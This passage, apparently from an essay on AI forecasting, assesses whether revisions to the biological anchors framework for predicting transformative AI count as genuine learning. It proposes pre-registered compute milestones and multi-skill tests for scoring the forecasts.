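Since 2020, revised inputs have moved the framework's forecast for transformative AI from the 2050s to about 2030. A sceptic could say the framework fits whatever people currently believe. Yudkowsky compares such frameworks to a theory that a coin always comes up heads on certain occasions, where the theorist picks the occasions after seeing how the coin landed.

A revision counts as learning if the evidence for the new value doesn't depend on the forecast date it produces. Crox's growth rates pass this test. Epoch AI estimated the compute in training runs and the efficiency of algorithms from data about existing systems, and would have published the same numbers if they had implied a date of 2070. Cotra had also said beforehand that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least, so replacing that part was not a retreat. Crox's new compute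 requirement does less well on the test because it rests on a guess that AI could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and people's sense of how close AI is must have influenced that guess.

Agreement with current opinion doesn't test the framework. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the revised date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", and that the anchors fit well with how far AI seems to have left to go. Crox knew those opinions when he chose his assumptions. The 2025 version of the model was also fitted to events up to 2025, so only later events can test it.

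Some revisions affect the anchors themselves. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training language models on too little data, and that the best balance was about twenty tokens, or word fragments, for every parameter. For a brain-sized network this means about 6 × 10^15 training examples, nearly ten times as many as Cotra's formula gives, which would raise the neural-network anchors by about one order of magnitude. A commenter under Cotra's 2022 post *two year update on my personal ai timelines* gave a reason the anchors could be lower. Animals have to live twice as long to get twice as much data, so brains may have many more connections than a machine with plentiful data would need. Someone who had said in advance that they would refit the formula to new scaling results would have to accept both corrections, and could not accommodate the evidence by adopting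 only the one that led to the date they liked.

### Commitments that would make the difference

Sarma and colleagues say the field has no resolved forecasts against which to calibrate its methods. They suggest that planners agree on observable triggers for changing their minds, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Those triggers are for people who expect transformative AI to arrive late. A user of the anchors also needs triggers for the opposite case, where compute keeps growing and it fails to appear.

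The table gives a possible schedule, starting from 10^30 effective FLOP in late 2026 and assuming that growth continues at 10.7 times a year. Slower growth would delay the dates without changing the levels of compute. The last column shows how far the absence of transformative AI by each date would favour Cotra's weights over the plain spread.

| Effective compute passed without arrival (FLOP) | Approximate date | Anchors to give up | Score against the plain spread (bits) |
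|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31.5 | Early 2028 | Lifetime, short horizon | +0.37 |
| 10^34.5 | Early 2031 | Genome, medium horizon | −0.46 |
| 10^38.5 | 2035 | Long horizon | −0.40 |
| 10^41 | 2037 | Evolution | No difference, both used up |

The 2031 row matters most. Cotra's weights put 44% of the probability between 10^31.5 and 10^34.5 FLOP, so they would lose their earlier lead over the ignorance prior if transformative AI did not arrive in that range. The gap in bits would still be small. But a forecaster who responded by lengthening the horizon or tightening the definition of transformative AI, instead of moving probability to the higher anchors, would be breaking a public commitment.

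The schedule can be tested only if the forecaster names in advance the event that counts as arrival and the source of the compute estimates. The event could be Cotra's own standard, economic growth of about 30% a year, with a stated allowance for the time a new technology takes to spread. The forecaster should also publish a range for each growth rate rather than a single value.

Scoring the framework on several events would be better than relying on one, and Cotra's formula allows this because it applies to networks of any size. She used it to estimate 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the video-game learner. Grok 4 used about 25 times that much, but on different tasks, so it isn't a clean test. She also inferred that 2020 models should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and thought this "not obviously inconsistent" with what she saw, but that is a very easy test to pass.

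A forecaster could make the same kind of estimate for twenty skills that machines don't yet have, recording the network size, horizon and predicted compute for each before anyone trains the network. Somebody else could make a plain spread for each skill from its own upper and lower limits, and after a few years they could compare scores. The errors would be related because the estimates would share the same constants and view of brains, so the twenty results would give less evidence than twenty independent ones, but still more than a single result.
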